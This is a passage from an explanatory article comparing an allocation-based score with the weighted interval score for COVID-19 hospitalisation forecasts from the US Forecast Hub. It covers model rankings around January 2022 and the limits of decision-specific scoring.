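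The comparison also includes a division by population alone, which uses no forecast. The table gives the scores for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, and the averages over the 13 weeks for which nine models had submitted every forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Allocation score, 3 January | Mean WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | Mean WIS, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
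| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 929 | 110 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 169 | 707 | 116 |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 1,089 | 169 | 483 | 87 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
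| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 | – | – |

On 3 January, 19,581 patients entered hospital, so at least 4,581 would have gone without a unit however the units were divided. Dividing them according to CU-select's forecast would have left another 669 patients without one. Using JHUAPL-Bucky's forecast would have left another 1,358 without one, although it had the second-best WIS that day.

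JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the outcomes in many states, and its wider intervals contained the outcomes more often. But dividing the supply according to its forecasts gave too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low, which the WIS penalised in state after state. Because the supply is fixed, only each state's share matters, so errors in the same direction do less harm to the division. CU-select's shares were more accurate overall, although Ohio's was too large.

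The two scores agreed better over the 13 weeks. Both ranked the same four forecasts ahead of the other five, though in a different order. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had the best WIS but only the fourth-best allocation score, and its weekly ranks on the two scores were not clearly related. USC-SI_kJalpha had the best WIS on 3 January but came last on both scores over the 13 weeks, so the ranking for a single day is not very reliable.

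Only the Hub's main combined forecast, and no individual model, beat the division by population over the 13 weeks. Population already accounts for much of the difference in need between states, and a model is useful here only if it improves on that. The combined forecast's improvement was modest, at 75 units a week out of 15,000. Because the score is measured in patients, an agency can compare such a gain with the errors it already makes in delivering supplies.

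As the small example suggests, the results depended on the size of the supply. Gerding and colleagues recomputed the 3 January scores for supplies from 200 to 60,000 units. The scores peaked near the actual need, and the ranking of the models was fairly stable. At the largest supplies, the common level lies high in the tails that the analysts had filled in, where scoring a filled-in distribution is most problematic.

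### What the allocation score leaves out

Gerding and colleagues describe the exercise as synthetic, and nobody actually made this decision. A real version would need a model of how many admitted patients require a ventilator or a drug. The evidence also comes from one wave in one country, and the weeks near the threshold of 15,000 contributed most of the differences between models.

The score counts a missing unit as equally harmful everywhere, so it does not account for equity. An agency could give more weight to a shortage in a vulnerable place. If a missing unit in the first place of the two-place example counted double, the best division would make the loss per missing unit times the probability of running short equal in both places, and they would get about 2.6 and 7.4 units instead of 2 and 8. Such weights do not capture a public demand that the division be fair or easy to explain,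 which may be hard to express as a loss.

The method also assumes that supplies do not affect need, so it suits beds and oxygen but not vaccines, which prevent some of the cases the forecast predicts. It covers a single decision, whereas an agency in an epidemic moves supplies week after week. It does not measure what a forecast adds to the judgement of officials who already have recent case counts and local knowledge. Gerding and colleagues suggest testing this by scoring how experts would divide the supplies without forecasts.

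### When users differ

The economist Andrew Patton argues that whoever asks for forecasts should announce the exact score in advance, rather than only naming a quantile. Ehm and colleagues agree for cases where forecasters are rewarded, as in competitions, but they list situations in which nobody can choose one score. For example, a national weather service has many kinds of user, and a company's costs may be unknown or confidential.

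Epidemic forecasts have the same difficulty. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes uses ranging from informing decision makers about the course of an epidemic to distributing medical supplies. An official who wants to inform the public has no obvious loss function, and a score built for dividing ventilators would serve that official badly. The forecast with means of 100 and 900, which was perfect for dividing ten units, would have caused a panic if announced to the public.

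A general score such as the WIS is a reasonable default for a hub with users like these, because it penalises errors at many levels and in every place. Gerding and colleagues propose that hubs add scores for particular decisions to those they already report. An agency with a known decision could then use the score that matches it, and everyone else the general one.
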